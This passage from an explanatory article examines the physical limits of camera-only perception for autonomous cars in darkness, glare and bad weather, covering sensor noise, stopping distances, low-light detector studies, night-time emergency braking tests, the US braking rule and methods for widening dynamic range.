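# Camera-only perception in darkness, high contrast and bad weather: the sensing limits for autonomous driving

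## How a camera-only car sees the road

In camera-only perception, an automated car senses the road using only visible-light video cameras, without lidar (ranging by laser) or radar. Software, today mostly neural networks, turns the video into a description of lanes, vehicles and people, or directly into steering and braking. Cameras are cheap, and they can read signs, signals and painted lines designed for human eyes. But a camera records only the light that reaches it, so darkness, glare, fog and a dirty lens affect how far the car can see, and therefore how fast it can safely drive.

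Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* traces camera-only driving to the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns, who fitted two Mercedes sedans with video cameras in 1994. A year later, his system did 95% of the driving on a 1,600-kilometre road journey. Lidar and radar became prominent when the American military held contests for robot vehicles. The winners in 2005 and 2007 combined both with cameras, and most of the industry followed. Tesla broke away in 2016, reasoning that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and enough computing power should be enough. Waymo, which leads the United States in paid driverless rides, disagrees. In TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems* (2026), its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov grants that human drivers prove that eyes can be enough, but only where the goal is to "approximately match" a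 human.

### The light on the road

Two units describe the light in a street. Illuminance, in lux, measures the light that falls on a surface. Luminance, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²), measures the light that leaves the surface towards a viewer, and this is the quantity that a camera responds to. For a matt surface the two are linked by

luminance = illuminance × reflectance / π

where reflectance is the share of light that the surface sends back. Dry asphalt reflects very roughly a tenth. The rounded values below follow from that figure.

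| Scene | Illuminance (lux) | Luminance of the road (cd/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Road in direct sun | 100,000 | 3,200 |
| Road under an overcast sky | 10,000 | 320 |
| Street-lit road at night | 10 | 0.3 |
| Unlit road, full moon | 0.2 | 0.006 |
| Unlit road, stars only | 0.001 | 0.00003 |

A sunlit road is thus about ten thousand times as bright as a street-lit one. In each row, a pedestrian's dark coat that reflects 5% of the light has half the luminance of the asphalt. Headlamps supply most of the useful light on the unlit road, and that light weakens quickly with distance.

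### From the lens to the neural network

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras and defences against them, describes camera perception in four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation, and the software that uses the image. The more photons an object emits or reflects, the higher the number the sensor records at its place in the image.

A car camera often sits behind the windscreen, and even clean glass affects the image slightly. In *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection*, Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon (2025) traced rays through a camera behind the windscreen of a Cadillac Escalade and found that refraction in the glass shifted points of light out of place in the image. The lens then gathers light through an opening called the aperture. Its f-number is the focal length divided by the diameter of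 that opening, so their lens, with a focal length of 16 mm and an opening of 9 mm, is an f/1.8 lens. The amount of light reaching the sensor is inversely proportional to the square of the f-number. They also simulated a plus-shaped opening with only 56% of the area and an f-number of 2.4. To keep the picture equally bright, the camera would have to amplify its signal about 1.8 times, which would also amplify the noise. Automotive lenses conventionally have a fixed aperture, so a car camera can't widen it at dusk the way an eye widens its pupil.

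The image sensor sits behind the lens and is a grid of millions of light-sensitive pixels. A pixel alone cannot distinguish colours, so manufacturers cover the grid with a colour filter array. The most common array, the Bayer pattern, repeats a block of two green pixels, one red and one blue. Each filter blocks light of the other colours, so some automotive sensors replace most of the coloured filters with clear ones, which let in more light but lose some colour information.

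Photons that get through the filter free electrons in the silicon, and the pixel stores them until the exposure ends. The number that it has gathered by then is its electron count, the raw signal from which everything later derives. Leaving aside losses in the glass, the filter and the silicon,

electron count ∝ luminance × exposure time × pixel area / (f-number)²

Exposure time is how long the pixel collects light for one frame. At 30 frames a second it cannot exceed about 33 milliseconds, and a long exposure blurs anything that moves. Suppose a camera uses 0.1 milliseconds in full sun and the full 33 at night. The night exposure is 330 times longer, but the street-lit road is ten thousand times dimmer, so it still yields only about a thirtieth of the electrons. On a sensor of a given size, larger pixels collect more light but make the image less sharp. TechInsights' *Automotive Image Sensors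 Walk the Tight Rope* (2026) describes the trade-off manufacturers face between meeting demand for higher resolution, which shrinks the pixels, and preserving low-light performance. A pixel 2 micrometres wide collects 44% as much light as one 3 micrometres wide.

When the exposure ends, a circuit converts each pixel's charge into a digital value. Most CMOS sensors, now the usual type, do this line by line, so the top and bottom of a frame show slightly different moments. These values form the raw image, which an image signal processor turns into an ordinary picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists the usual steps. The processor subtracts the black level, the value that a pixel returns even in total darkness, and replaces dead or hot pixels with estimates from their neighbours. It fills in the two colours that each pixel's filter blocked (demosaicing),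 smooths out noise, and corrects the colours. Finally, it compresses the recorded range of brightness into the much smaller range that a screen can show (tone mapping).

None of these steps adds light, and some can lose information. Smoothing can remove a faint figure along with the noise around it, and tone mapping can merge two nearly equal shades of grey that were distinct in the raw image. A detector may therefore miss a pedestrian that the sensor did record. The processor also has to finish each frame before the next arrives. Higher Education Press' *Why Self-Driving Cars Still Struggle to See the Road Clearly* (2026), a summary of a review by Xinle Gong and Zhihua Zhong, reports that current noise reduction for dim scenes is too slow for real-time driving.

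Kühr and colleagues point out that software often uses the finished picture to set the sensor's exposure and amplification. Each setting is therefore based on an earlier frame. When a car leaves a tunnel, the camera takes its first bright frames with an exposure chosen for the dark.

Neural networks use the picture in different ways. A detector draws a box around each object and labels it, and a separate program plans the path. An end-to-end system, which Miller says Tesla uses, turns camera images into driving commands without producing a list of objects that engineers could inspect. Either way, the network has to infer distance, because a pixel records how much light came from a direction, not how far it travelled. The network can compare views from two cameras or successive frames as the car moves. Dickmanns's cars relied on successive frames and needed several to locate a car that had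 cut into the lane ahead, a dangerous delay at motorway speed. Networks have improved enormously since then, but they still have to estimate the distances that other sensors measure.

### Passive and active sensors

A camera is a passive sensor, meaning that it only records the light that reaches it. It is still passive when headlamps light the scene, because it does not time the light's return. Lidar is an active sensor. Waymo says its lidar sends out millions of laser pulses and measures how long each takes to bounce back. A pulse returns from an object 90 m away after 0.6 millionths of a second, by day or by night. Radar works in a similar way, using radio waves a few millimetres long. It also measures how fast an object approaches or recedes, but it gives a coarser picture than lidar. A thermal camera is also passive, but it records the infrared radiation that warm bodies emit, so a pedestrian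 shows up without any lamp.

### Who drives with cameras alone

The cameras matter more when no person is responsible for the driving. In driver assistance, a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, however much of the steering the system does. A driverless system must drive without that backup within its operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather and light its makers designed it for, and must detect when it leaves them. The industry calls this Level 4.

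Tesla, which removed radar from its cars in 2021 and 2022, sells a driver assistance system called FSD (Supervised) and operates a driverless service called Robotaxi. Tesla puts its American fleet at over three million cars, though not all of them use FSD (Supervised). Robotaxi is far smaller. In early December 2026, Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that a crowd-sourced count put the service at more than 1,300 vehicles, including the Cybercab, which has no pedals or steering wheel. Tesla has not made clear whether the ten million miles in the title include supervised ones.

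In October 2026 the Chinese carmaker XPeng won approval for Level 4 demonstration service throughout Guangzhou. Its robotaxi takes a "pure vision" approach without lidar or high-definition maps, according to 郑's *小鹏获批广州全域L4级Robotaxi示范运营资质* (2026). The robotaxi is probably camera-only, though that description doesn't rule out radar. On 25 November XPeng began carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, as IT之家's *小鹏Robotaxi开启主驾无人载客体验，已获批L4级示范运营资质* (2026) reported. The company aims to offer rides without any safety operator in 2027.

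Waymo is the main counterexample. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024). It also drives far more miles than Tesla's driverless service. Tesla's best driverless week up to late October was 558,000 miles, while Waymo averaged 3.90 million miles a week in the second quarter (Lambert, 2026). Some companies fall between the two, having started with cameras and added other sensors. Miller reports that in late 2025 the supplier Mobileye was building a robotaxi in which a camera system and a lidar-and-radar system run in parallel, each meant to be able to drive safely on its own, and that the British start-up Wayve fed video directly into its networks but sometimes used radar too.

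### How far is far enough

Whether a car sees well enough is a question about distance. It must detect an obstacle while it still has room to stop, and that room is

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. The first term is the ground that the car covers before the brakes bite, and the second is the braking itself. Take a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, which has to include the exposure, the image processing, the network and the brakes, and a braking rate of 6 m/s², a firm stop on a dry road. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) the car needs 7.5 m plus 18.75 m, about 26 m. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) it needs 15 m plus 75 m, which makes 90 m. Doubling the speed quadruples the braking term, and a faster computer can shorten only the other one. On a wet road that allows just 4 m/s², the 90 m grow to about 128 m, so rain can lengthen the stop while it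 shortens the view.

Solving the same formula for speed gives the highest safe speed for a known range of sight. A car that can detect an unlit obstacle only within 50 m should drive no faster than about 22 m/s, or 78 km/h.

In good light, a suitable camera has enough resolution for these distances. Bar-Shalom and colleagues modelled a camera with 2,048 pixels across a 25-degree field of view. At that resolution, a person 1.7 m tall spans about 300 pixels from head to foot at 26 m and nearly 90 at 90 m. A wide-angle lens puts far fewer pixels on the person. Pixel counts also don't measure how much useful information the pixels hold.

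### Three ways to lose a pedestrian

At night, too few photons may reach the camera from a person 90 m away. The electron counts the sensor records for a dark coat and for the road behind it then differ by less than their random variation, and the person's outline disappears from the image. Part of that variation comes from the light itself, so no sensor can remove it. A longer exposure, a wider aperture or larger pixels help because each collects more light.

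Other scenes have enough light, but the range of brightness in the frame is too wide for the sensor. When the sun is low above a shaded crossing, the pixels that face the sky saturate while those that face the crossing record almost nothing. A longer exposure saturates more of the sky, and a shorter one loses a pedestrian in the shade. A sensor could in principle record both, but its range is limited by how many electrons each pixel can hold and how much noise its circuit adds. Engineers have already widened that range considerably.

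Fog, spray, mud and reflections inside the lens scatter or block light before it reaches the sensor. The electron count may look normal even though many of the photons come from the wrong place or the right ones never arrive. A longer exposure increases the stray light and the useful light in the same proportion. A wiper can clear mud from the glass but can't remove fog between the car and the pedestrian.

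On a wet road at night, darkness, high contrast and bad weather can all affect the same camera frame. A pedestrian's coat may be dark, with oncoming headlamps thousands of times brighter, and drops on the glass spread the headlamps' light across the part of the image where the pedestrian stands.

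## Low light: too few photons

A pixel's electron count varies from frame to frame even when nothing in the scene changes, because photons arrive independently of one another. A pixel that averages 100 electrons may collect 92 in one frame and 107 in the next. The typical size of this variation, called shot noise, is the square root of the average count. The count therefore varies by about 100, or 1%, when the average is 10,000 electrons, but by about half the signal when the average is 4.

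The circuit that measures the charge adds an error of its own, the read noise, which stays the same however much light arrives. The two errors are independent, so their squares add. With N for the electron count and r for the read noise, both in electrons,

signal-to-noise ratio = N / √(N + r²)

In good light, N is far larger than r² and the signal-to-noise ratio is close to √N, so doubling it takes four times the light. In near-darkness, r² dominates and the ratio approaches N / r, so halving the light halves the ratio.

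Better electronics can reduce r, but even with r at zero the ratio is only √N, because photons arrive at the lens at random. A better sensor can also raise N by turning more of the arriving photons into electrons. If a sensor already converts half of them, a perfect one would only double N, which would improve the ratio by about 41%. Raising the camera's gain, or ISO setting, amplifies the signal and the noise by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

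### A pedestrian in the headlamps

For a matt surface that fills the pixel's view, the count is

electron count = illuminance × reflectance × lens transmission × exposure time × sensitivity / (4 × f-number²)

Suppose that headlamps put 3 lux on clothing that reflects 10% of the light. The camera's f/1.8 lens transmits 90% of the light that enters it, and the exposure lasts 11 milliseconds. The sensor yields 32,000 electrons for each lux-second of light that reaches it and has a read noise of 0.83 electrons. Both sensor values come from a Samsung sensor. Each pixel then collects 7.3 electrons, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.6. These assumptions are fairly favourable, since the windscreen would absorb some light and a coat that reflects 5% would return half as much.

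The table repeats the sum for other light levels. The last column pools 280 pixels, roughly the area of a distant pedestrian.

| Light on the coat (lux) | Electrons per pixel | Ratio per pixel | Ratio with no read noise | Ratio over 280 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 73 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 143 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 43 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 1.4 |

At 3 lux, eliminating read noise would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by only 5%. At 0.03 lux, it would more than triple the ratio, but few people would want to rely on so little light, whether they or the car were driving.

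The illuminance on a pedestrian, in lux, equals the headlamps' combined intensity in that direction, in candelas, divided by the square of the distance in metres. Putting 3 lux on a coat therefore takes 7,500 candelas at 50 m and 30,000 at 100 m. Low beams also point downwards to spare oncoming drivers. If the lamps sit 65 cm above the road and the upper edge of the beam drops by 1 cm per metre, that edge meets the road after 65 m. Beyond that point, a pedestrian on the side facing oncoming traffic gets only scattered light, though makers usually let the beam reach further along the kerb.

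In *Performance Limitations Analysis of Visual Sensors in Low Light Conditions*, Tong, Xing and colleagues (2022) tested two common object detectors on a proving ground under controlled night lighting. The car's low beams improved recognition only when the object was less than 87.5 m away. Detection was also worse when the object moved sideways. Faster R-CNN, the slower two-stage detector, outperformed the single-stage YOLOv5 in most scenarios.

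### Why the limit is gradual

A pedestrian covers many pixels, and combining them improves on the poor signal-to-noise ratio of 2.6 in a single pixel. A front camera with 3,840 pixels across 120 degrees has about 32 pixels per degree, so a person 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide, standing 100 m away, covers about 31 by 9 pixels, or 280 in all. Averaging n pixels of similar brightness multiplies the ratio by √n, which gives about 43 for the whole figure. A neural network does something similar when its early layers combine neighbouring pixels, and the human eye also pools signals from its receptors in the dark.

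Pooling loses detail. An average over the whole figure can show that something is there, but not whether it has legs or which way it faces. The network also has to pool the right pixels before it knows where the person is.

With a fixed beam, doubling the distance cuts the light on the coat to a quarter, and the person covers a quarter as many pixels, so the camera receives a sixteenth of the photons from that person. In the example, a beam that gives 3 lux at 50 m produces a pooled signal-to-noise ratio of 87 there, 19 at 100 m and less than 4 at 200 m. Albert Rose, who worked on early television cameras, put the threshold for reliably telling a shape from noise at about five. The person therefore fades into the noise gradually over a long stretch of road.

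These ratios compare the coat with complete blackness, which flatters the camera. A detector has to tell the coat from whatever is behind it. If the two return N₁ and N₂ electrons per pixel, the ratio that matters is

contrast-to-noise ratio = |N₁ − N₂| / √(N₁ + N₂ + 2r²)

If the background is four-fifths as bright as the coat, the counts at 3 lux are 5.9 for the background and 7.3 for the coat. The ratio is 0.38 per pixel, or 6.4 when the software averages 280 pixels on each side. At 0.75 lux the pooled ratio drops to 2.8. At the same distance, the person is just detectable at 3 lux but not at 0.75 lux, where no software can reliably recover the outline from a single frame. Someone in a pale jacket against an unlit field would be easy to detect at either light level, so on a dark road the colour of the background can matter as much to a camera as the power of the headlamps.

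### Ways to collect more light, and their prices

A longer exposure is the simplest remedy. Going from 11 to 33 milliseconds triples the count in the example to 22 electrons and raises the signal-to-noise ratio per pixel to 4.6. On a straight road this adds little blur, because a pedestrian crossing at 1.5 m/s, 100 m ahead, moves less than one pixel in 33 milliseconds. But when the car turns at 20 degrees a second, as it might at a junction, the image shifts about 7 pixels in 11 milliseconds and 21 in 33. The distant pedestrian is 9 pixels wide, so the longer exposure smears the figure over more than twice its width.

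Larger pixels collect more light but reduce sharpness. Doubling the width of each pixel quadruples the count to 29 electrons and cuts the pedestrian to about 15 by 5 pixels. The signal-to-noise ratio per pixel rises to 5.4, compared with 5.2 from averaging four of the small pixels in software. At this light level, large pixels therefore have little advantage over software averaging, and they prevent the camera from using the full resolution by day. They help more when the count falls below about one electron, because one large pixel adds read noise once instead of four times. A larger lens with a proportionally larger sensor collects more photons from the pedestrian, but it takes up more room behind the windscreen and costs more.

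If clear filters doubled the count in the example, the ratio would rise from 2.6 to 3.7. But the camera would have fewer coloured pixels, and colour in the dark is already noisy, so it would be harder for software to tell a red lamp from an amber one.

Combining frames works like a longer exposure, but software can partly remove the motion blur by shifting the frames to line up the moving scene. Four frames double the signal-to-noise ratio. At 30 frames a second, the oldest is a tenth of a second old when the newest arrives. A car at 30 m/s travels 3 m in that time, which is small compared with a stopping distance of 90 m. If a pedestrian has just stepped out from behind a van, the older frames show only the van, and averaging them in makes the person fainter.

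High beams supply more photons, but they dazzle oncoming drivers, so a car can't keep them on in traffic. A thermal camera avoids the shortage of visible light.

### A detector as the light fades

Formulas can predict how noisy an image becomes, but not when a neural network stops finding people in it. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, May 2026) measured that point by darkening raw images in small steps. The study used a detector trained on AODRaw, a public collection of raw photographs that includes night, rain and fog. The AODRaw test images contain 4,690 people, many in traffic scenes.

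Average precision measures how completely and correctly a detector finds objects, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The scores here are averages over ten levels of strictness about how closely the predicted box must match the true one. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that the detector misses 70% of people. In one comparison on real dark images, the detector scored 30% on this average and 63% when a half-overlapping box counted as a match.

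For the real photographs, the researchers sorted people by the mean electron count inside their boxes and divided them into ten groups with about 500 correct detections each. Average precision stayed between 28% and 35% in every group. But the darkest group had to span 3 to 34 electrons to include enough people, so any collapse near its lower end would not show in the average. A detector can look robust to low light simply because the benchmark contains few very dark pedestrians.

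To fill the gap, Pais and colleagues took images of 500 of the best-lit people and made one darker copy of each at every light level. They converted pixel values back into electrons and randomly removed photons, so that the copies had realistic shot noise as well as lower brightness. Nothing else in the picture changed, including the person's size.

Average precision was about 30% at electron counts in the thousands and 29% near 1,000. It fell to 10% at 14 electrons and 6% at 11, and below 3.5 electrons the detector found nobody. The pedestrian in the headlamp example, at 7.3 electrons, would fall in the range where this detector barely worked.

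In that experiment, however, the researchers left the gain unadjusted, so the darker copies reached the network as nearly black images. A real camera would turn up its gain. They repeated the test with the gain raised in proportion to the lost light:

| Mean electrons per pixel | Average precision, gain fixed | Average precision, gain adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 965 | 29% | 29% |
| 101 | 23% | 28% |
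| 33 | 18% | 27% |
| 14 | 10% | 26% |
| 8 | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | not tested | 19% |

Both columns have the same number of photons. At 8 electrons, the score falls from 29% to 24% with the gain adjusted and to 3% without the adjustment, so most of the collapse comes from how the system scales a dark image, which a maker can correct. The remaining loss, about a third of the original score at 2 electrons, is closer to the effect of the light shortage itself on this detector. It is smaller than the per-pixel ratio would suggest, as one would expect if the network pools pixels.

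The synthetic images seem to be a fair substitute for real ones. When Pais and colleagues matched people in darkened images with people of similar size and brightness in real ones, average precision was 31% on the synthetic set and 30% on the real set. Dimming the images without adding the right noise gave 33%, which would make detection in the dark look slightly easier than it is.

Two features of the study limit how well its results apply to cars. First, the photographs came from a Sony A7M3, a consumer camera whose pixels are about 6 micrometres wide. Each gathers four times as much light as a 3-micrometre pixel behind a lens with the same f-number, so a car camera reaches the same low photon counts in a brighter street. Second, detection was much worse for people who appeared smaller. On the real images, average precision was 11% for people whose boxes covered less than about 14,500 pixels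 and 36% for those between 14,500 and about 23,600, while a pedestrian 100 m from a wide-angle car camera covers only a few hundred pixels.

### Working from the raw image

Ordinary image processing can erase faint differences that the sensor recorded, so several groups have trained detectors on raw images. This does not increase the amount of light captured, but it may let the detector use more of it.

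*Dark-ISP* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed processing steps with small adjustable ones trained together with the detector. One part corrects colour, and the other stretches the dark tones by an amount that varies across the image. On LOD, a set of 2,230 night photographs from a Canon camera, a mid-sized network reached an average precision of 59.1% with ordinary colour images, 67.3% with standard processing of the full raw data, and 70.4% with Dark-ISP. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping the finer brightness steps of the raw file, and only about 3 points came from the learned processing.

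*RAWild* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reran several such methods under the same conditions, and the ranking changed. Dark-ISP scored lower than default processing on LOD with the same type of mid-sized network. RAWild's own method, which learns a brightness curve for the whole image and a colour correction for each region, raised the LOD score from 58.8% to 69.1%. With a stronger network, a Swin Transformer, default processing alone reached 69.8% and RAWild's method 69.9%, so the better network removed nearly all of the method's advantage on LOD. On AODRaw, which mixes day and night, the method still improved the same Swin network's score by almost 10 points.

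*ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) reports separate scores for AODRaw's low-light images. Its detector estimates which regions are dark and treats green pixels differently from red and blue ones, since green usually holds more signal in the dark. Average precision in low light rose from 16.1% on ordinary images to 20.9%, and the detector still ran at 38 frames a second on a desktop graphics card. The gain in normal light was slightly larger, from 21.0% to 26.7%, so the method makes better use of raw data in general but doesn't close the gap between low and normal light.

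These results may not fully carry over to driving. LOD's eight categories include cars, buses and bicycles, but also chairs, bottles and dining tables, and no people. The photographs come from consumer cameras, not from moving cars with short exposures. Still, a gain of a few points from the same light is useful, and it suggests that any current car software that relies on images made for human viewing doesn't yet use everything the sensor collects.

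A bolder approach uses a generative model to redraw the dark frame as if the scene had been lit. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor*, trained a detector on such redrawn night images and scored 87.1% on ExDark, a set of 7,363 dark photographs, against 76.6% for the best rival enhancement method. A detection counts as correct here if its box overlaps the true one by at least half, so these scores aren't comparable with the stricter averages above. The model fills in plausible shapes learned in training, which may help when the evidence is faint and ambiguous. Where the sensor recorded nothing distinguishable, the result is only a guess, and it may convincingly show an object that isn't there or leave out one that is.

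To save computing time, the system relights a frame only when the detector's highest confidence score falls below 30%. A clearly lit car would therefore prevent relighting even if the detector missed a pedestrian beside it. The driving test took place in a simulator, on a race track with traffic cones.

### Emergency braking in the dark

Studies of automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its driver fails to, show how complete vehicles perform at night. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) builds on an earlier finding that systems with pedestrian detection reduce police-reported pedestrian crashes by day but not at night.

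The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, introduced a night test of pedestrian automatic braking in 2022. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reported that only 4 of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half got a basic score or no credit. The four were the Ford Mustang Mach-E, Nissan Pathfinder, Toyota Camry and Toyota Highlander, all of which combine a camera with radar.

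Kidd and Spivey then examined how clothing and street lighting affect the result. A 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester each drove at 40 km/h toward an adult-sized dummy crossing the road, with no road lighting, 10 lux at the crossing or the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends. The Forester's system uses a pair of cameras and no forward radar, while the other two combine a camera with radar.

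The camera-only Forester did far better than the other two cars. *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* (Zino) reports that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Forester hit it once. Reflective strips make a person conspicuous to a driver by sending headlamp light straight back towards the car, but they had the opposite effect on the CR-V and CX-5, neither of which slowed at all for a dummy wearing them. The Forester's one collision also happened with the strips, at 10 lux, but it still lost more than 80% of its speed, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025).

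A shortage of photons can't explain a failure that gets worse when the pedestrian reflects more light. Bright bands on an otherwise dark figure may instead break up the outline the software has learned to recognise, and they might also saturate the surrounding pixels. Street lighting also had uneven effects. With the dummy in white, the CX-5 slowed less as the lighting increased.

Three cars are too few to rank types of sensor, and the speed was low. With the reaction time and braking rate used earlier, a car at 40 km/h needs about 16 m to stop. Headlamps that give 3 lux at 50 m give about 29 lux at 16 m, so this test falls in the rows of the table where a camera has enough light. The Forester's result is good evidence that two cameras and sound software can handle a dark crossing at town speeds, but the test didn't measure how far the same cameras can see on an unlit main road.

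AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that cars tested by the American motoring association AAA avoided 60% of night-time collisions in 2025, up from none in 2019. High-visibility clothing again had mixed effects, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Many of these systems also use radar, so neither the improvement nor the remaining 40% of collisions can be attributed to cameras alone.

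### The American braking rule

The United States has adopted a safety rule that covers night performance, but carmakers do not have to meet it yet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted the rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that these vehicles will have to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. The rule lets carmakers choose the sensors, so a camera-only car can comply.

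Carmakers petitioned NHTSA to change its automatic emergency braking rule. In November 2024 the agency corrected one test scenario and clarified the warning requirements but denied their other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's trade association, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule.

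On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move major carmakers' deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". The public has 60 days from publication to comment, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule.

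The standard requires cars to brake for pedestrians at up to 45 mph (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Under the same assumptions as before, a car at that speed needs about 44 m to stop on a dry road. At that distance, the pedestrian in the headlamp example covers about 1,500 pixels, with about nine electrons in each. That should be enough light for a camera to detect the person, unless the coat nearly matches its background or the beam passes below it. The problems NHTSA found at night are therefore probably due more to current sensors and software than to the physics of light.

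Safety campaigners consider the extra two years unnecessary. Perez quotes a statement from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which found the proposal confounding because the same transport department is speeding up approval of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

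## Dynamic range: bright and dark in one frame

Dynamic range is the ratio of the brightest to the darkest level that a sensor can record together. Engineers usually give it in decibels:

dynamic range (dB) = 20 × log₁₀(brightest level / darkest level)

Every 20 dB multiplies the ratio by ten, so 120 dB is a million to one. A scene also has a dynamic range, the ratio of its highest luminance to its lowest. *Neural Exposure Fusion for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Bömer and colleagues, 2024) is the source for the figures in the last four rows below.

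| Decibels | Ratio | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 256 to 1 | 8-bit picture with evenly spaced levels |
| 70 | 3,200 to 1 | Good conventional sensor, one exposure |
| 120 | 1 million to 1 | Typical outdoor scene |
| 140 | 10 million to 1 | Upper end for car sensors |
| 180 | 1 billion to 1 | Extreme scene, such as a tunnel mouth or low sun |

### A tunnel exit and an oncoming headlamp

Suppose a car is about to leave a tunnel lit to 10 lux, and a pedestrian in a dark coat stands just inside the exit. If the coat reflects 5% of the light, its luminance is 0.16 cd/m². The sunlit asphalt outside has a luminance of 3,200 cd/m², which is 20,000 times as high, a range of 86 dB. A white van in the sun raises the range to about 104 dB. The range probably gets near 180 dB only if the frame includes the sun or its reflection. The car can drive without detail in the sun's disc, so its camera can have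 less range than the whole scene, as long as the overexposed patch stays small.

Night scenes can require just as wide a dynamic range. Suppose an oncoming headlamp with a lens of 100 square centimetres sends 500 candelas towards the camera. Its luminance is 50,000 cd/m². A coat that receives 0.3 lux and reflects 10% of it has a luminance of about 0.01 cd/m². The lamp is about five million times as bright as the coat, a range of 134 dB. With 3 lux on the coat, the range is 114 dB.

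In *ISETHDR*, Liu, Shah and Wandell (2025) estimate that lamps in night driving scenes are four to six orders of magnitude brighter than the dark regions, a range of 80 to 120 dB. Lalanne, Malinge and colleagues (2018), in *A 750 K Photocharge Linear Full Well*, expected the dynamic range of a realistic scene for a car camera to exceed 130 dB.

### Changing the exposure between frames

If a camera can vary its exposure from 0.1 to 33 milliseconds between frames, a sensor with a range of 70 dB gains another 50 dB, enough to work both in full sun and on a street-lit road. But each frame still spans only 70 dB, so in the tunnel the camera can capture either the road outside or the pedestrian inside, but not both.

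When a scene's brightness range exceeds the sensor's, the exposure setting determines whether bright or dark detail is lost. *Neural Network Generalization* (2019) compared three ways of setting the exposure for a car detector. Setting it by the brightest part of the image worked worst, because a bright sky led to a short exposure that left the cars too dark. In *Neural Auto Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection*, Onzon, Mannan and Heide (2021) trained a network to pick the best exposure for the detector. This raised average precision by more than 5 points over conventional automatic exposure. All of the gain came from better exposure settings, since the sensor's range was no wider.

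*Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026) proposes giving every block of 16 by 16 pixels its own exposure time. A network sets the times from a preliminary image and must choose them so that the seams between blocks don't look like real edges. The sensor must be able to expose each block separately, and an 8-megapixel frame has about 32,000 of them.

### Four ways to widen the range

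In one exposure, a pixel that holds up to 10,000 electrons and has a noise of 3 electrons covers a range of about 70 dB. Sensor makers have four main ways to extend this range and often combine them.

A sensor can extend its dynamic range by taking several exposures in turn, such as a long one for the shadows and a short one for the highlights. The processor divides each pixel's count by the exposure time to put the exposures on the same scale, then merges them, ignoring saturated pixels. *Performance Characterization and Tuning of a Charge-Splitting High Dynamic Range 4-Tap CMOS* (Feng, Kagawa and colleagues, 2025) gives the added range as 20 × log₁₀ of the ratio between the exposure times, so a ratio of 100 adds 40 dB. This method works with ordinary pixels and a little extra memory.

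The drawback of merging exposures is ghosting. *Automotive 3.0 µm Pixel High Dynamic Range Sensor with LED Flicker Mitigation* (Oh, Velichko and colleagues, 2020) describes an onsemi sensor that takes a 16.6-millisecond exposure followed by a 0.13-millisecond one. When the car turns at 20 degrees a second, the image shifts by about 11 pixels during the long exposure. A cyclist therefore appears as a smear in the long exposure and as a sharp figure near one end of that smear in the short one. If the cyclist wears a bright jacket and dark trousers, the merged image can take the jacket from one exposure and the trousers from the other, so the two don't line up.

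Feng and colleagues reduce ghosting by interleaving the exposures. Each pixel sends its charge to four separate stores in turn and repeats the cycle 100 times per frame, so all four exposures cover nearly the same moments. The sensor reached a dynamic range of 126 dB. However, its pixels are 16.8 micrometres wide and have 64 times the area of the 2.1-micrometre pixels in several current car sensors, so the prototype is still far from an 8-megapixel car camera.

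A sensor can extend its dynamic range by reading the same charge at two gains. To measure a pixel's charge, the circuit moves the electrons onto a small capacitor and reads the voltage. A high gain, meaning more voltage per electron, lifts a faint signal above the circuit's own error but reaches the voltage limit sooner. In the STMicroelectronics pixel that Lalanne and colleagues built, the limit is 0.8 volts. That corresponds to 5,000 electrons at the high gain and about 27,000 at the low one, so the low-gain reading adds nearly 15 dB of dynamic range. Both readings come from one exposure, so they can't cause ghosting. But they don't help once the photodiode, the part of the pixel that collects the light, is full.

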